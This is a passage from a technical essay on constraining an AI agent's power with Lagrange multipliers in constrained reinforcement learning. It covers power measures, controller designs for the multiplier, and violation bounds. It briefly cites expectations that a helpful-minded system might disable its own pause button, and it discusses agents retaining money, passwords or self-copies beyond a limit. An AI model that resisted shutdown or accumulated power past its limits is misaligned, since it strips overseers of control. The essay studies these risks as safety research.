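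*Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) uses a more general version of this idea. A goal such as "never enter the room" concerns a whole path, but it becomes an ordinary set of states once each state records the history that led to it. Ten states and six steps already give a million possible histories. Recording only the running maximum of power requires far fewer states. If power takes whole values from 0 to 10, it multiplies the number of states by 11.

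It still has drawbacks. The policy needs m as an extra input, because the right action in a room can depend on how much of the allowance the agent has already used. The costs add up to the peak only if they are not discounted, so each run has to end. Once the agent has reached a power level of 10, it can return to that level and stay there without adding to the total cost. A designer who cares about both the peak and its duration needs two limits, each with its own multiplier.

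### A cost learned from whole runs

A multiplier can also work with a cost that doesn't break down into steps. Low, Kumar and Sanner (2023) tested this with side effects in *Safe MDP Planning by Learning Temporal Patterns of Undesirable Trajectories*. They wanted to avoid enlarging the state because that can make the main task harder to compute and requires designers to know the possible side effects in advance. Instead, they labelled complete runs as having no side effect, a mild one or a severe one, and trained a neural network to predict the label from the whole sequence of states and actions. The limit d applied to the share of runs in each category.

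The update for λ could in principle stay the same, because it uses only an average cost and a limit. Improving the policy was harder, because a run's label does not show which action caused the side effect. The simpler of the two methods makes every action in a bad run less likely. The preferred method traces the prediction back through the classifier and a model of the environment, so it can adjust the steps that affected the prediction.

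In one test, an agent had to cross a plane to reach a goal, with a dirty zone in between. A run with fewer than two steps in the zone counted as having no side effect, two or three steps as a mild one, and four or more as a severe one. The target was for 95% of runs to have no side effect. An agent trained only on reward caused a side effect in almost every run. The preferred method almost always met the target in the last stretch of training, and the simpler method never did. In a second test, the agent had to heat a building without overheating a server room. The simpler method failed in every training run, while the preferred method succeeded in most.

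This is good evidence that a Lagrangian can handle a learned, non-additive cost, but it comes from small problems with favourable conditions. Each classifier in these two tests trained on nearly 200,000 labelled runs and was about 99% accurate. The preferred method also needs a model of how the environment responds to each action, which is much easier to write for a heating system than for an office of people.

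Some of the theory also still applies. If the agent picks one of two policies at random before each run, its average cost lies between theirs, whatever the cost measures. Mixing policies this way can therefore still close the duality gap, provided that the policy's network can represent the mixture.

### When the agent becomes more skilled

Turner and colleagues point out that their measure, POWER, counts lottery winnings as attainable because some policy picks the winning ticket, even though the buyer doesn't know which ticket that is. They therefore define a version that uses only the policies the agent knows how to follow. Under this version, measured power can rise without the agent gaining access to anything.

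In their example, an agent can end up in any of five final states, but reaching two of them requires finding one particular action among an astronomical number. With random rewards between 0 and 1, an untrained agent that acts at random has a power of 0.5. Once it can reach the three easy states at will, its power is 0.75, the average of the highest of three random rewards. If it learns to reach all five, its power rises to 0.83, although the environment has not changed.

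Suppose the limit is 0.6. At the starting point, the untrained agent meets the limit but the trained agent exceeds it. The trained agent can get back under the limit by entering one of the final states, where its power drops to 0.5 because it has no choices left. So λ rises as the agent learns, which pushes the agent to give up its options.

In *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment*, Hayashi and Takahashi (2025) argue that an idealised learning agent's *variational empowerment*, an approximation that replaces a hard calculation with a learned one, rises as the agent's policy approaches the best possible policy. In their formula, the rise comes from the shrinking gap between the two policies, while the term for empowerment itself need not change. Their argument is purely theoretical, but it suggests that a learned estimate could rise even when the exact quantity does not.

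Some of this is real power rather than measurement error, because a more skilled agent can influence more. A limit on its power is therefore partly a limit on its competence. If the designer wants to limit access to resources and not skill, the measure should hold skill constant. One way is to calculate power with the same set of reference policies throughout training. Those policies will eventually understate what the agent can do, so the designer would have to replace them from time to time and reconsider d each time.

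### Choosing the limit

What a limit of 4 means depends on how power is measured. If the power scores are in bits, the narrow plan's 2 bits correspond to 4 distinguishable outcomes, the broad plan's 10 bits to 1,024, and the limit of 4 bits to 16. The best mixture follows the broad plan in a quarter of runs, so it meets the limit with an average of exactly 4 bits, yet it averages 259 outcomes. If harm grows with the number of outcomes, averaging the bits hides most of the harm.

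POWER also compresses large differences in how many options an agent has. If an agent can move to any of n states and stay there, and rewards are random between 0 and 1, its POWER is n/(n + 1). Raising the limit from 0.90 to 0.99 therefore takes the agent from 9 options to 99. The limits that Low and colleagues use are easier to interpret, because people know what it means for 5% of runs to cause a side effect, but the practitioner still has to choose the value.

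A limit is useful only if some policy can meet it and still do the job. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of making an omelette, which requires breaking eggs. A rule that the agent must always be able to return to its starting state would forbid the omelette, however high the reward. They conclude that constraints are too inflexible for a general measure of side effects and prefer a penalty. But their example is an objection to a limit of zero. A higher limit would allow for breaking eggs, though someone would have to know how high to set it.

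The designer can find the range of useful limits by measuring the costs of a few reference policies before training. In the two-plan example, that range would be between 2, the cost of the narrow plan, and 10, the cost of the broad one. With a real system, the equivalent of the narrow plan is hard to find, because the least powerful way to do the job may be unknown until training finds it.

Mujtaba and colleagues report power scores on MACHIAVELLI relative to an agent that acts at random, which scores 100. Averaged over ten games, an agent trained only for game points scored 164 on power and earned 29.7 points. An agent trained with a fixed penalty on harmful actions scored 106 and earned 27.7. Agents that Mujtaba and colleagues steered with classifiers, at half strength, averaged 96 but earned only 15.6. These results come from different methods, so they don't form a single trade-off curve,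 but they suggest that a limit just above the random agent's score might reduce game points only a little, while one just below it might reduce them a lot.

The lowest achievable level also depends on the source of power. An agent with access to the true labels brought its score down to 31 for social influence and 39 for money, but only to 56 for physical power. That agent could therefore meet a common limit of 50 for social influence and money, but not for physical power.

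Tasks differ in the same way. Booking a meeting room requires almost no power and running a warehouse requires a lot, so a single limit would be too loose for one or impossible to meet for the other. Separate limits solve that problem but require people to make more decisions. They also require a reliable way of telling which task the agent is doing, because an agent booking a room under the warehouse limit could take far more power than it needs.

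### Measuring human power instead

A designer who worries about AI power mainly because people might lose theirs could measure human power directly. Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, propose a measure for this purpose. For each goal g that a person might have, let V(g) be the probability that they would reach it if they tried, given their knowledge, habits and mistakes. Their power is then:

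W = log₂ Σ V(g)^ζ

The sum runs over all the goals, and a value of ζ above 1 favours reliable options. With ζ = 2, a person who can choose between two certain outcomes has 1 bit of power. A person who can only choose between two coin tosses, each with its own pair of outcomes, has 0 bits, because each of the four goals can be reached with a probability of ½, and log₂(4 × (½)²) = 0.

Heitzig and Potham want an AI system to increase an aggregate of this quantity across people. To use a multiplier, a designer could set a floor on W and have λ rise whenever W falls below it. The AI system would not break this limit by becoming more skilled alone. It could also use a lot of power in ways that leave people's options intact.

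That freedom is also the idea's main weakness. Heitzig and Potham describe an AI system that does research and shares all its findings, some of which only the AI system can understand. Human power rises, but the AI system's rises more. They also expect that a system maximising their measure might disable its own pause button if it considered itself very helpful. A floor on human power weakens this incentive, because the system gains nothing by exceeding it, but doesn't remove the incentive when human power is close to the floor.

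A floor on a person's power can also make doing nothing a violation. Heitzig and Potham trained a robot in a small grid where a locked door blocked a person's way. In all five training runs, it learned to fetch the key, open the door and step aside. If a floor were set above the blocked person's power, an idle robot would violate it from the start. A designer who wants to prevent harm without requiring help would have to set the floor relative to the power the person would have if the robot did nothing.

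The measure also fails the requirement that a cost stay fixed. What a person can achieve depends on what the robot will do, so V(g) changes as the robot's policy changes. Heitzig and Potham expect the part of their method that models human behaviour to converge reliably, but are less certain about the part that trains the robot.

Measuring human power by empowerment would avoid the need to list goals, but it can rank useless options above useful ones. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues construct a case in which a person has four possible goals and three steps to act. A robot can either let the person flip seven switches unrelated to any goal, or let them reach whichever goal they want. The switches give 9 bits of empowerment, while the useful option gives about 3.7. A limit on an AI system's own empowerment would have the same fault, because it would restrict harmless switches more tightly than one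 decisive capability.

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also suggest monitoring people's power from the logs of a deployed system. Their method needs two statistics: how often people achieve their goal, and how many of the listed goals a typical interaction satisfies, whether or not anyone wanted them. Together these give a lower bound on how much the outcomes reveal about what people were trying to do. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues call the result a measurement, not a training signal. With four possible goals, a system that always satisfies exactly one goal, and never the one the person wants, has a bound of 0.4 bits, so a system trained with a multiplier on the bound would get credit for reliably doing the wrong thing. The rate at which people achieve their goals does not have this flaw. It lies between 0 and 1 and applies to whole interactions, much like the side-effect labels of Low and colleagues,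 but someone has to record what each person was trying to do.

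## Why does the multiplier oscillate, and what damps it?

Even if a power cost meets all four requirements, λ may never settle. In the two-plan example, it kept rising and falling with a step size of 0.02. The table shows that example rerun with a step size of 0.05, starting from λ = 0.05. Each row is an *iterate*, the policy after a given training step.

| Iterate | λ | Plan followed | Power cost | Change in λ |
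|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | Broad | 10 | +0.30 |
| 2 | 0.35 | Broad | 10 | +0.30 |
| 3 | 0.65 | Narrow | 2 | −0.10 |
| 4 | 0.55 | Narrow | 2 | −0.10 |
| 5 | 0.45 | Broad | 10 | +0.30 |
| 6 | 0.75 | Narrow | 2 | −0.10 |
| 7 | 0.65 | Narrow | 2 | −0.10 |
| 8 | 0.55 | Narrow | 2 | −0.10 |
| 9 | 0.45 | Broad | 10 | +0.30 |

From iterate 5 onwards, a cycle of one broad iterate and three narrow ones repeats. The average power cost over the cycle is (10 + 2 + 2 + 2)/4 = 4, exactly the limit. But the designer wants a single policy that follows the broad plan in a quarter of its runs, and each iterate follows either the broad plan or the narrow one in all of its runs.

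The smaller step of 0.02 kept λ between 0.48 and 0.60, compared with 0.45 to 0.75 for this one, but the power cost jumps between 2 and 10 in both cases. Averaging λ doesn't help either, because its average over this cycle is 0.6, and at that value the agent always follows the narrow plan.

Dual ascent gives only *average-iterate convergence* here, meaning that the average over all the policies so far approaches the best solution. It doesn't give *last-iterate convergence*, in which the current policy itself approaches that solution. A designer could use the average by saving every policy and drawing one at random before each run, but most people train a single network and deploy the final version. Moskovitz and colleagues note that policies trained this way often alternate between meeting the constraint and maximising reward, and rarely do both at once.

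### Why λ lags behind the cost

The agent in the table switches plans instantly, whereas a neural network changes gradually. Let p be the probability that the agent follows the broad plan. Its expected reward is 6 + 4p and its expected power cost is 2 + 8p, so the best policy within the limit has p = 0.25. The penalised reward is 6 + 4p − λ(2 + 8p), which changes by 4 − 8λ per unit of p. If learning moves p at that rate, and λ grows at α times the excess power, then:

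dp/dt = 4 − 8λ

dλ/dt = α(8p − 2)

Differentiating the first equation and substituting the second gives:

d²p/dt² = −64α(p − 0.25)

The same equation describes a weight on a frictionless spring. As long as p stays between 0 and 1, it oscillates around 0.25 forever, while λ oscillates around 0.5.

John Platt and Alan Barr derived the general version in 1988. As Stooke and colleagues restate it, a learner with parameters x minimises a function f (here, the negative of the reward) subject to g = 0, where g is the cost minus the limit. Its motion then follows:

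ẍ + Aẋ + αg∇g = 0, where A = ∇²f + λ∇²g

Here ẋ is the velocity of the parameters, ẍ is their acceleration, and ∇g is the direction in which the cost rises fastest. The last term acts like a spring, pulling the learner back towards the limit. The middle term acts like friction, with a strength that depends on how sharply f and g curve. Platt and Barr showed that if A provides friction in every direction, the learner converges to a solution that meets the constraint, although it may oscillate on the way.

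In the two-plan example, reward and power are both linear in p, so A is zero and there is no friction. The same is true of any CMDP written in terms of state and action frequencies, as Paternain and colleagues do in their proof. Neural network training adjusts weights instead of frequencies, so there is usually some curvature, which can add or remove friction.

λ oscillates because it accumulates past violations. Engineers call this *integral control*, and it always reacts late. λ is still rising when the power cost peaks, and it stops rising only when the cost has fallen back to the limit. The penalty is heaviest at that point, so it pushes the cost well below the limit. In a regular oscillation, λ therefore lags the cost by a quarter of a cycle. Stooke and colleagues found this lag when training a simulated four-legged robot.

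A larger α makes λ react faster. If the example starts with the right p but the wrong λ, quadrupling α halves both the length of each cycle and the size of the swings in p.

With discrete training steps, the order of the updates also affects the swings. *On PI Controllers for Updating Lagrange Multipliers in Constrained Optimization* (Sohrabi, Ramirez and colleagues, 2024) cites an earlier result on problems like the frictionless example. Updating the policy and λ simultaneously makes the swings grow without bound, while updating λ first and then using its new value to update the policy keeps them bounded. The four-step loop described earlier updates λ first, which limits the swings but doesn't damp them.

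### Adding friction

Stooke and colleagues add two terms to the integral, making a *PID controller*, short for proportional, integral and derivative. After each batch of runs, the program:

1. Measures the average cost J_C and its excess over the limit, Δ = J_C − d.
2. Measures how much the cost has risen since an earlier reading, ∂ = max(0, J_C − J_C,prev).
3. Updates the accumulated excess, I ← max(0, I + Δ).
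4. Sets λ = max(0, K_P Δ + K_I I + K_D ∂).

The three K's are *gains*, which set the strength of each term. Suppose d = 4, K_P = 0.1, K_I = 0.05 and K_D = 0.1. The power cost rises from 5 to 6, which brings I from 7 to 9. Then λ = 0.2 + 0.45 + 0.1 = 0.75. If the cost next falls to 3, I drops to 8 and λ becomes −0.1 + 0.4 = 0.3. With the integral term alone, λ would have fallen only from 0.45 to 0.40.

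The proportional term adds the missing damping. In Platt and Barr's equation, it adds β∇g∇gᵀ to A, where β is the proportional gain, and this addition is never negative. In the two-plan example, it adds a damping term equal to 64β times the speed of p. Setting β = √α/4 brings p back to 0.25 as fast as possible without overshooting.

The derivative term raises λ while the cost is rising, even if the cost is still under the limit. It ignores falls in cost, so it doesn't slow them. Stooke and colleagues warn that the derivative term may be prone to instability. The integral term is still necessary because, once the cost settles at the limit, the excess and the change are both zero, and λ has to come entirely from the accumulated excess.

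Damping λ works only if the policy changes gradually. The agent in the table always switches to the better plan. With K_P = K_I = 0.05, it repeats the same cycle of one broad iterate and three narrow ones, and λ peaks at 1.15 instead of 0.75. No rule for λ alone can make this agent mix the plans reliably, because the agent is indifferent between them only at exactly λ = 0.5.

### The Safety Gym experiments

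Stooke and colleagues tested their controller in Safety Gym, a set of simulated tasks in which a robot earns reward for reaching goals or pressing buttons and incurs a cost for touching hazards. The limit on total cost per 1,000-step episode was 25 for a simple point robot moving to goals (PointGoal1) and 50 for a car pressing buttons (CarButton1). For a four-legged robot with 12 joints, it was 50 on DoggoGoal2 and 200 on DoggoButton1.

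With only the integral term, the cost in most environments either oscillated or overshot and settled slowly. Raising K_I made the oscillations shorter and smaller until they disappeared, as expected from the spring equation, but high values also reduced the reward. On DoggoButton1 with K_I = 0.1, λ swung between such extreme values that, for much of training, the agent put almost no weight on reward or almost none on cost.

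Adding a proportional term with K_P = 0.25 or 1 gave a better compromise. On DoggoGoal2, it reduced most oscillations to the noise level when K_I was above 0.0001, and the reward stayed fairly high when K_I was below 0.1. Stooke and colleagues also added up the violations over training without letting time under the limit offset them. The proportional term lowered this total in all four tasks when K_I was below 0.1. Adding the derivative term on DoggoButton1 removed the remaining overshoot.

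In 2020, these results were the best yet on the benchmark. They show that the controller tolerates a wide range of gains, but each point averaged only four runs, and the researchers tuned the gains by hand.

The right gains, like the step size of dual ascent, depend on the units of reward. Stooke and colleagues address this by rescaling the gradients, which are the directions in which the policy's parameters should move to raise the reward or the cost. They multiply the cost gradient by:

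β∇ = ‖∇J_R‖ / ‖∇J_C‖

With this rescaling, reward and cost influence the policy equally at λ = 1, whatever their units. The researchers tested this on PointGoal1, with K_I = 0.001 and K_P = 0.1, by multiplying the rewards by 0.1, 1 and 10. The three learning curves were nearly identical with rescaling but differed greatly without it.

But rescaling changes what λ means. The penalty per unit of power becomes λ × β∇, so a designer has to record both numbers to compare that penalty across versions of a system.

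### Does the multiplier find the right value?

Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues compared automatic updates with an exhaustive search in *An Empirical Study of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025). They used a point robot on four navigation tasks, each with a cost limit of 25. For each task, they trained agents at 25 fixed values of λ and found the value at which the cost met the limit. They trained other agents with ordinary dual ascent and averaged the results over 10 random seeds.

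Performance was highly sensitive to λ. Reward fell when λ was above its best value, and that value differed between tasks with no pattern that would help a designer guess it. The best value tended to rise with task difficulty but dropped again for the hardest task. Spoor and colleagues did not rescale rewards or gradients, so some of this variation may only reflect differences in units.

Dual ascent matched the best fixed λ on two tasks and beat it on the other two, which is the strongest evidence here for tuning λ automatically. Spoor and colleagues attribute the gains to the path of training. With λ starting near zero, the agent first learns to collect reward and only later comes back under the limit, while an agent with a fixed penalty is cautious throughout. That path is worrying if the limit is on power, because the agent learns its most powerful behaviour first.

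They also compared dual ascent with a controller that had proportional and integral terms but no derivative term. The table gives the share of training steps with violations after the agent first reached the limit, averaged over six seeds.

| Task | Dual ascent | Proportional and integral |
|---|---|---|
| Circle1 | 44.7% | 17.3% |
| Goal1 | 47.3% | Never reached the limit |
| Button1 | 24.4% | 26.6% |
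| Push1 | 20.8% | 2.2% |

The controller made λ much steadier in every task, but it made the cost steadier in only some. Spoor and colleagues conclude that stability then depends on how the gains are chosen. Their comparison puts the controller at a disadvantage, though, because they tried only one setting, K_P = K_I = 0.0001, while dual ascent had a step size of 0.035. By their formulas, the controller's integral term was 350 times weaker than dual ascent's update, which may be why the controller never brought the cost down to the limit in Goal1.

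*Saute RL* (2022) also found no significant difference between PID control and the ordinary update, even after considerable tuning. In a task with a simulated car, PID control reduced the average cost from 16.65 to 13.72 but made the worst episodes worse, raising the cost that only 1% of episodes exceeded from about 64 to 83.

### Later designs

Sohrabi and colleagues proposed a controller called *νPI*, which smooths the signal before the proportional term acts on it. If e is the latest excess over the limit and ξ is its running average, the update is:

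ξ ← νξ + (1 − ν)e

λ ← λ + κ_i e + κ_p(ξ − ξ_prev)

The coefficient ν sets how much weight old readings get, and κ_i and κ_p are the gains. With ν = 0, νPI is an ordinary proportional-integral controller. Sohrabi and colleagues prove that νPI includes several popular forms of momentum, a technique that speeds up ordinary training by carrying part of each step over to the next. Momentum can worsen λ's oscillation because it keeps pushing λ in its previous direction.

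νPI was tested against momentum methods on a classification problem for which the right multipliers could be calculated. Each method used the settings that came closest to those multipliers after 5,000 steps. Only νPI converged, while the momentum methods tested kept oscillating. The paper's other experiments, on removing connections from image classifiers and on fairness, show that νPI works with neural networks, but none involved reinforcement learning.

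Sohrabi and colleagues also explain why a simpler fix fails. *Dual restarts* set λ back to zero as soon as the cost is under the limit, to stop it from pushing the cost down too far. A noisy measurement or a brief dip in the cost can trigger a restart by mistake. In the two-plan example, with a step of 0.05, λ would go from 0 to 0.3 to 0.6 and back to 0. Two of every three iterates would follow the broad plan, for an average power cost of 7.3. This happens because restarts remove the slow fall of λ after a violation, which would otherwise keep the average at the limit.

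Moskovitz and colleagues designed ReLOAD to make the last iterate converge, and they prove that it does. It uses *optimistic* updates, which replace the latest gradient with twice that gradient minus the previous one. For λ, the change becomes η(2e − e_prev) = η·e + η(e − e_prev), so optimism amounts to adding a proportional term as strong as the integral one. ReLOAD applies the same correction to the policy. It was tested on small discrete problems and simulated robots. A policy that approaches the right mixture would solve the problem in the table, if its network can represent that mixture.

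The most recent design, from *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), borrows a technique called active disturbance rejection control, or *ADRC*. It treats everything that moves the cost, apart from λ, as a single disturbance. An *observer* estimates this disturbance from recent costs, and the method adjusts λ to cancel it. The design also replaces the fixed limit d with a target r that starts at the agent's current cost and falls smoothly to d.

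Combining the equations gives a PID controller that follows r instead of d. Its gains depend on how fast the observer adapts, and the program sets this speed from measured costs. The moving target avoids a sudden jump in λ at the start, but it allows early violations. Suppose the agent in the two-plan example starts with a steady power cost of 10, and r closes the gap at a rate of 0.1 per update. After 10 updates the target is still 8.4, and it takes about 50 to reach 4.2.

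Zhang and colleagues tested four standard learning algorithms on RacecarGoal, in which a simulated racing car drives to goals around hazards. The table gives the share of training episodes whose cost exceeded the limit of 25, followed by the average cost, across five seeds.

| Algorithm | Dual ascent | PID | ADRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 80.9%, 54.2 | 72.3%, 49.0 | 47.1%, 30.1 |
| TRPO | 64.3%, 43.7 | 49.3%, 30.9 | 34.0%, 22.0 |
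| DDPG | 71.4%, 40.8 | 72.1%, 40.3 | 68.4%, 39.4 |
| TD3 | 75.3%, 42.6 | 73.3%, 41.6 | 71.2%, 39.7 |

ADRC helps PPO and TRPO substantially but makes little difference to DDPG and TD3. Even in its best result, a third of the episodes exceed the limit. In a separate test, removing the moving target from the PPO version raised the violation rate from 33% to 65%, so much of the benefit appears to come from setting an easier target at the start.

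Some of the improvement in other tasks came from excessive caution. For a simulated hopping robot trained with TRPO, replacing PID control with ADRC reduced violations from 39% to 1%, but the average cost fell to 12, less than half the limit, and the reward fell by a quarter.

ADRC still needs some tuning, although Zhang and colleagues present it as a way to avoid careful tuning. In their tests with PPO on RacecarGoal, changing one gain from 0.01 to 1 raised the violation rate from 20% to 70%, which was still below the 79% for PID control.

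### When power is slow and costly to measure

All these robots incur a cost as soon as they touch a hazard, and a simulator can report that cost at every step. Stooke and colleagues ran 104 simulated environments in parallel for each update. Measuring an AI system's power, by contrast, may require estimating how well it could pursue many goals, or judging complete runs, so the measurements are likely to be out of date, noisy and few.

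Delay in measuring the power cost reduces damping. If the controller in the two-plan example receives each measurement after a short delay τ, the damping falls from 64β to roughly 64(β − ατ), where β is the proportional gain and α is the integral gain. The swings die out only if β is greater than ατ. In ordinary dual ascent, β = 0, so the swings grow. Raising β or lowering α offsets the delay.

But a strong proportional term passes every measurement error straight into λ. It can also destabilise training if it reacts to measurements of a policy that has since changed. A weak integral term is safer on both counts, because if the measurements are right on average, their errors tend to cancel out as they accumulate. However, each swing lasts longer, and an agent may keep power it gained during a swing.

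Smoothing, as in νPI, reduces noise but adds delay. Stooke and colleagues smoothed their proportional term with a coefficient of 0.95, so the measurements in the smoothed value are on average about 19 updates old. If a designer measures power only once every 50 policy updates, the same coefficient gives an average age of about 950 policy updates. Taking fewer but larger measurements also reduces noise and adds delay.

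Noise would most affect methods that depend on differences between readings. If successive errors are independent, the optimistic formula 2e − e_prev has five times the variance of a single reading. ADRC depends on differences even more, since it sets the speed of its observer from the largest ratio of changes in the cost's acceleration to changes in the cost. If two noisy readings are almost equal, that ratio can become very large. The moving target needs only a starting value and a schedule, so it would carry over more easily, as long as the designer can accept the early excess.

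A designer can also make the policy updates smaller. The policy then changes less between readings, so an old reading stays more accurate. Training takes longer, but this remedy requires no extra information about the agent's power.

Spoor and colleagues suggest deploying the best policy from all of training instead of the last one. This suits an accurate but resource-intensive measurement, because the designer can save policies and evaluate only a few candidates thoroughly. In the two-plan example, the designer would pick a narrow iterate, with a reward of 6 instead of the mixture's 7, but the broad iterates would still have run during training.

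## How much power can an agent gain before the penalty catches up?

How many broad iterates run before the penalty takes effect depends on how far λ has to climb.

Suppose the broad plan earns 100 instead of 10, the power costs stay at 2 and 10, the limit stays at 4, and the agent must follow one of the two plans. (If it could do nothing, it would mix doing nothing with the broad plan at λ = 10, much as the agent with a reward of 40 did at λ = 4.) The plans now score the same when 100 − 10λ = 6 − 2λ, which gives λ = 11.75.

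λ starts at 0.05, and with a step size of 0.05, each broad iterate adds 0.30 to it. The agent follows the broad plan for 39 iterates before λ reaches 11.75, compared with only two when the plan earned 10. After that, the agent enters the same cycle of one broad iterate and three narrow ones as before.

As long as λ stays above zero, every update adds η(J_C − d) to it. The total excess during a climb is therefore:

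Σ(J_C − d) = (λ_end − λ_start) / η

In this example, the total excess is 11.7/0.05 = 234, from 39 iterates that each exceed the limit by 6. A more tempting plan raises λ_end, so the agent exceeds the limit by more in total before the penalty stops it.

A larger step size makes λ rise faster. *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets the step size to λ_max, the highest value λ may take, for agents that adapt from one episode to the next without retraining. On average, λ peaks within three episodes in the navigation and velocity tasks, and around the tenth in a task called DarkRoom. But to choose λ_max, the researchers first had to try fixed penalty weights from 0.3 to 1,000. They kept the largest one up to which the agent still earned more than 75% of its unpenalised reward.

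In the two-plan example, a step size of 2 would cut the first run of broad iterates from 39 to one. This works because the agent switches plans instantly. With a network that changes gradually, a large step size can make λ swing between extremes, as it did for the four-legged robot.

A designer can also start λ high, for example at 20. Each iterate on the narrow plan then lowers λ by 0.10, so the agent follows that plan for 83 iterates, until λ drops below 11.75 and the same one-in-four cycle begins. Over the first 1,000 iterates, the agent follows the broad plan 230 times with the high start and 279 times with the low one. The high start prevents the initial burst of violations but only delays the others, because a limit of 4 on expected power allows the broad plan in a quarter of runs.

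### Violations that cancel out

The *signed violation* is the sum of J_C − d over all iterates, so iterates under the limit offset those over it. The *positive-part violation* is the sum of max(0, J_C − d), which counts only the iterates over the limit. Over one cycle, the signed violation is 6 − 2 − 2 − 2 = 0, while the positive-part violation is 6, or 1.5 per iterate. The positive-part violation keeps growing as long as training continues.

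Dual ascent limits only the signed sum of violations, in which time spent under the limit offsets time spent over it. If λ never goes above some ceiling, that sum can't exceed the ceiling divided by η, however long training lasts. But the agent can still break the limit in every cycle while λ stays under the ceiling.

Efroni, Mannor and Pirotta (2020), in *Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs*, drew attention to these "error cancellations". They studied agents that learn an unknown environment over K episodes. For methods that solve a linear program before each episode, they proved that the positive-part violation grows no faster than √K, ignoring logarithms and factors for problem size. For methods that update a multiplier, they could prove this only for the signed violation. They thought this difference came from the mathematics of dual ascent, not from a weakness in their proof.

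Müller, Alatur and colleagues (2024), in *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs*, gave the first positive-part guarantee for an efficient method that updates the policy and a multiplier together. They reward the policy for staying random and let λ leak a little at each step:

λ ← (1 − ητ)λ + η(J_C − d)

Their bound grows as K^0.93, only slightly slower than K itself. In simulations with five states and five actions, the ordinary method kept breaking the limit indefinitely, while theirs settled. A larger learning rate made the ordinary method oscillate faster but did not make the oscillations smaller. The researchers found the simulation settings by experiment, because with the settings from the theory the benefit takes many episodes to appear.

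The leak makes the power cost settle above its limit. When λ stops changing, the leak and the update balance, so J_C − d = τλ. With τ = 0.01 and λ near 11.75, the excess is about 0.12. It grows with the reward an agent can gain from power, because more reward requires a higher λ. In the theory, longer training uses a smaller τ to reduce the excess.

*Optimal Strong Regret and Violation in Constrained MDPs via Policy Optimization* (Stradi, Marchesi and colleagues, 2024) achieves its √K guarantee by replacing the gradually rising multiplier with one that is zero while the estimated cost is within the limit and jumps to a large fixed value when it is not. To set that value, the designer has to know how far below the limit the safest policy would stay. The guarantee also depends on how the policy learns, because an agent that switches plans instantly would alternate between the two plans, for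 an average power cost of 6. The paper therefore pairs the rule with a learning algorithm built for rewards that change unpredictably.

Zuo, Wang and He (2026), in *Near-Constant Strong Violation and Last-Iterate Convergence for Online CMDPs*, prove that the positive-part violation can stay nearly constant if the program aims below the limit at first. But that near-constant amount includes an early phase in which the proof assumes the worst possible violation in every episode. The length of that phase grows with at least the ninth power of the number of steps per episode, which is a factor of about 2 million for five steps.

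The table compares the bounds. The last column shows how many times longer training must last to halve the average violation, if violations grow as fast as the bound allows.

| Method | Kind of violation | Growth over K episodes | Extra training to halve the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efroni and colleagues, linear program | Positive-part | √K | 4 times |
| Efroni and colleagues, multiplier | Signed | √K | 4 times |
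| Müller and colleagues | Positive-part | K^0.93 | About 20,000 times |
| Stradi and colleagues | Positive-part | √K | 4 times |
| Zuo and colleagues | Positive-part | Nearly constant | 2 times |

These results cover problems with a manageable number of states. *Last-Iterate Guarantees for Online Reinforcement Learning in Structured Constrained MDPs* (Tran, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) extends the approach to large problems in which a limited set of features describes each state and action. It also reduces the number of episodes needed to bring the final policy within ε of the best one from about ε⁻¹⁴ to ε⁻⁶. For ε = 0.1, that is a million episodes instead of 100 trillion, ignoring constant factors. The guarantee covers the final policy, which a designer would deploy, but not the agent's behavior while learning it.

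All the multiplier methods in the table assume Slater's condition. Most start λ at zero, so their first policies face no penalty. Müller and colleagues point out that an algorithm needs extra information to explore an unknown environment without violations, because otherwise the only way to find out that an action is unsafe is to try it.

A known safe policy is one kind of extra information. *Cancellation-Free Regret Bounds for Lagrangian Approaches in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2023) describes a method that runs such a policy first, without violating the constraints during that phase. For a limit on power, the safe policy could be the narrow plan. However, an agent that only follows the narrow plan learns little about how much power the broad plan would bring, and the program needs that information before it lets the agent explore.

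### Power that outlasts an episode

In the analysis by Efroni and colleagues, every episode starts from the same state. Similarly, in the robot benchmarks, a robot that hits a hazard in one episode begins the next with a cost of zero. Power may not reset this way, because an agent could keep passwords, money, copies of itself on other machines or the trust of people it has dealt with. Its expected power cost would then depend on everything it had done before as well as its current policy.

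Suppose each broad iterate permanently adds 0.1 to the agent's power. If the measure counts all the power the agent holds, the excess grows with each broad iterate and λ climbs faster. The agent switches to the narrow plan after 32 iterates instead of 39. But by then it has accumulated 3.2 extra units of power, so the narrow plan has a power cost of 5.2. Both plans now break the limit, and λ rises by at least 0.06 at every iterate from then on.

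A rising λ helps if the agent can give power back. At λ = 12, returning all 3.2 units would be worth 38.4 points of adjusted reward per iterate, a strong incentive. But if the agent has made copies that it can't recall, a higher λ changes nothing. The agent can no longer meet the limit, so the usual guarantees no longer apply.

The designer could instead count only the power gained in each run. Then λ behaves as it did before, and the calculation excludes retained power. After 1,000 iterates from the low start, the agent has followed the broad plan 279 times and holds 27.9 units of retained power, nearly seven times the limit. With the high start, it holds 23 units.

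Positive-part violation also misses this problem. Zuo and colleagues argue for it using the example of automated anaesthesia, where a few severe breaches may cause irreversible harm. It is the better measure for that case if each breach shows up in a policy's expected cost. But a policy that follows the broad plan in a quarter of its runs has an expected power cost of exactly 4, so its positive-part violation is zero. After 1,000 runs, the policy would still have kept 25 units of power.

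### Would a simulator solve the problem?

A natural reply is that the agent should learn in a simulator. Resetting the simulator deletes any copies and returns any money, so violations during training harm nobody. Müller and colleagues accept much of this, but their objection to signed violation applies to agents that learn without a simulator and must respect the limit while they learn.

This is a good answer for robots, but for power it first assumes that the agent cannot gain any power outside the simulator. A designer who trains an agent on a live computer network, or with real people, does not have such a simulator.

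The simulator must also offer the same rewards for power as the real world. Suppose the broad plan earns 10 in the simulator and 100 after deployment, and training ends with λ near 0.5. If λ keeps updating after deployment, the agent follows the broad plan for 38 iterates while λ climbs to 11.75, compared with 39 iterates without the simulator. If the designer freezes the policy instead, nothing corrects it when the reward increases.

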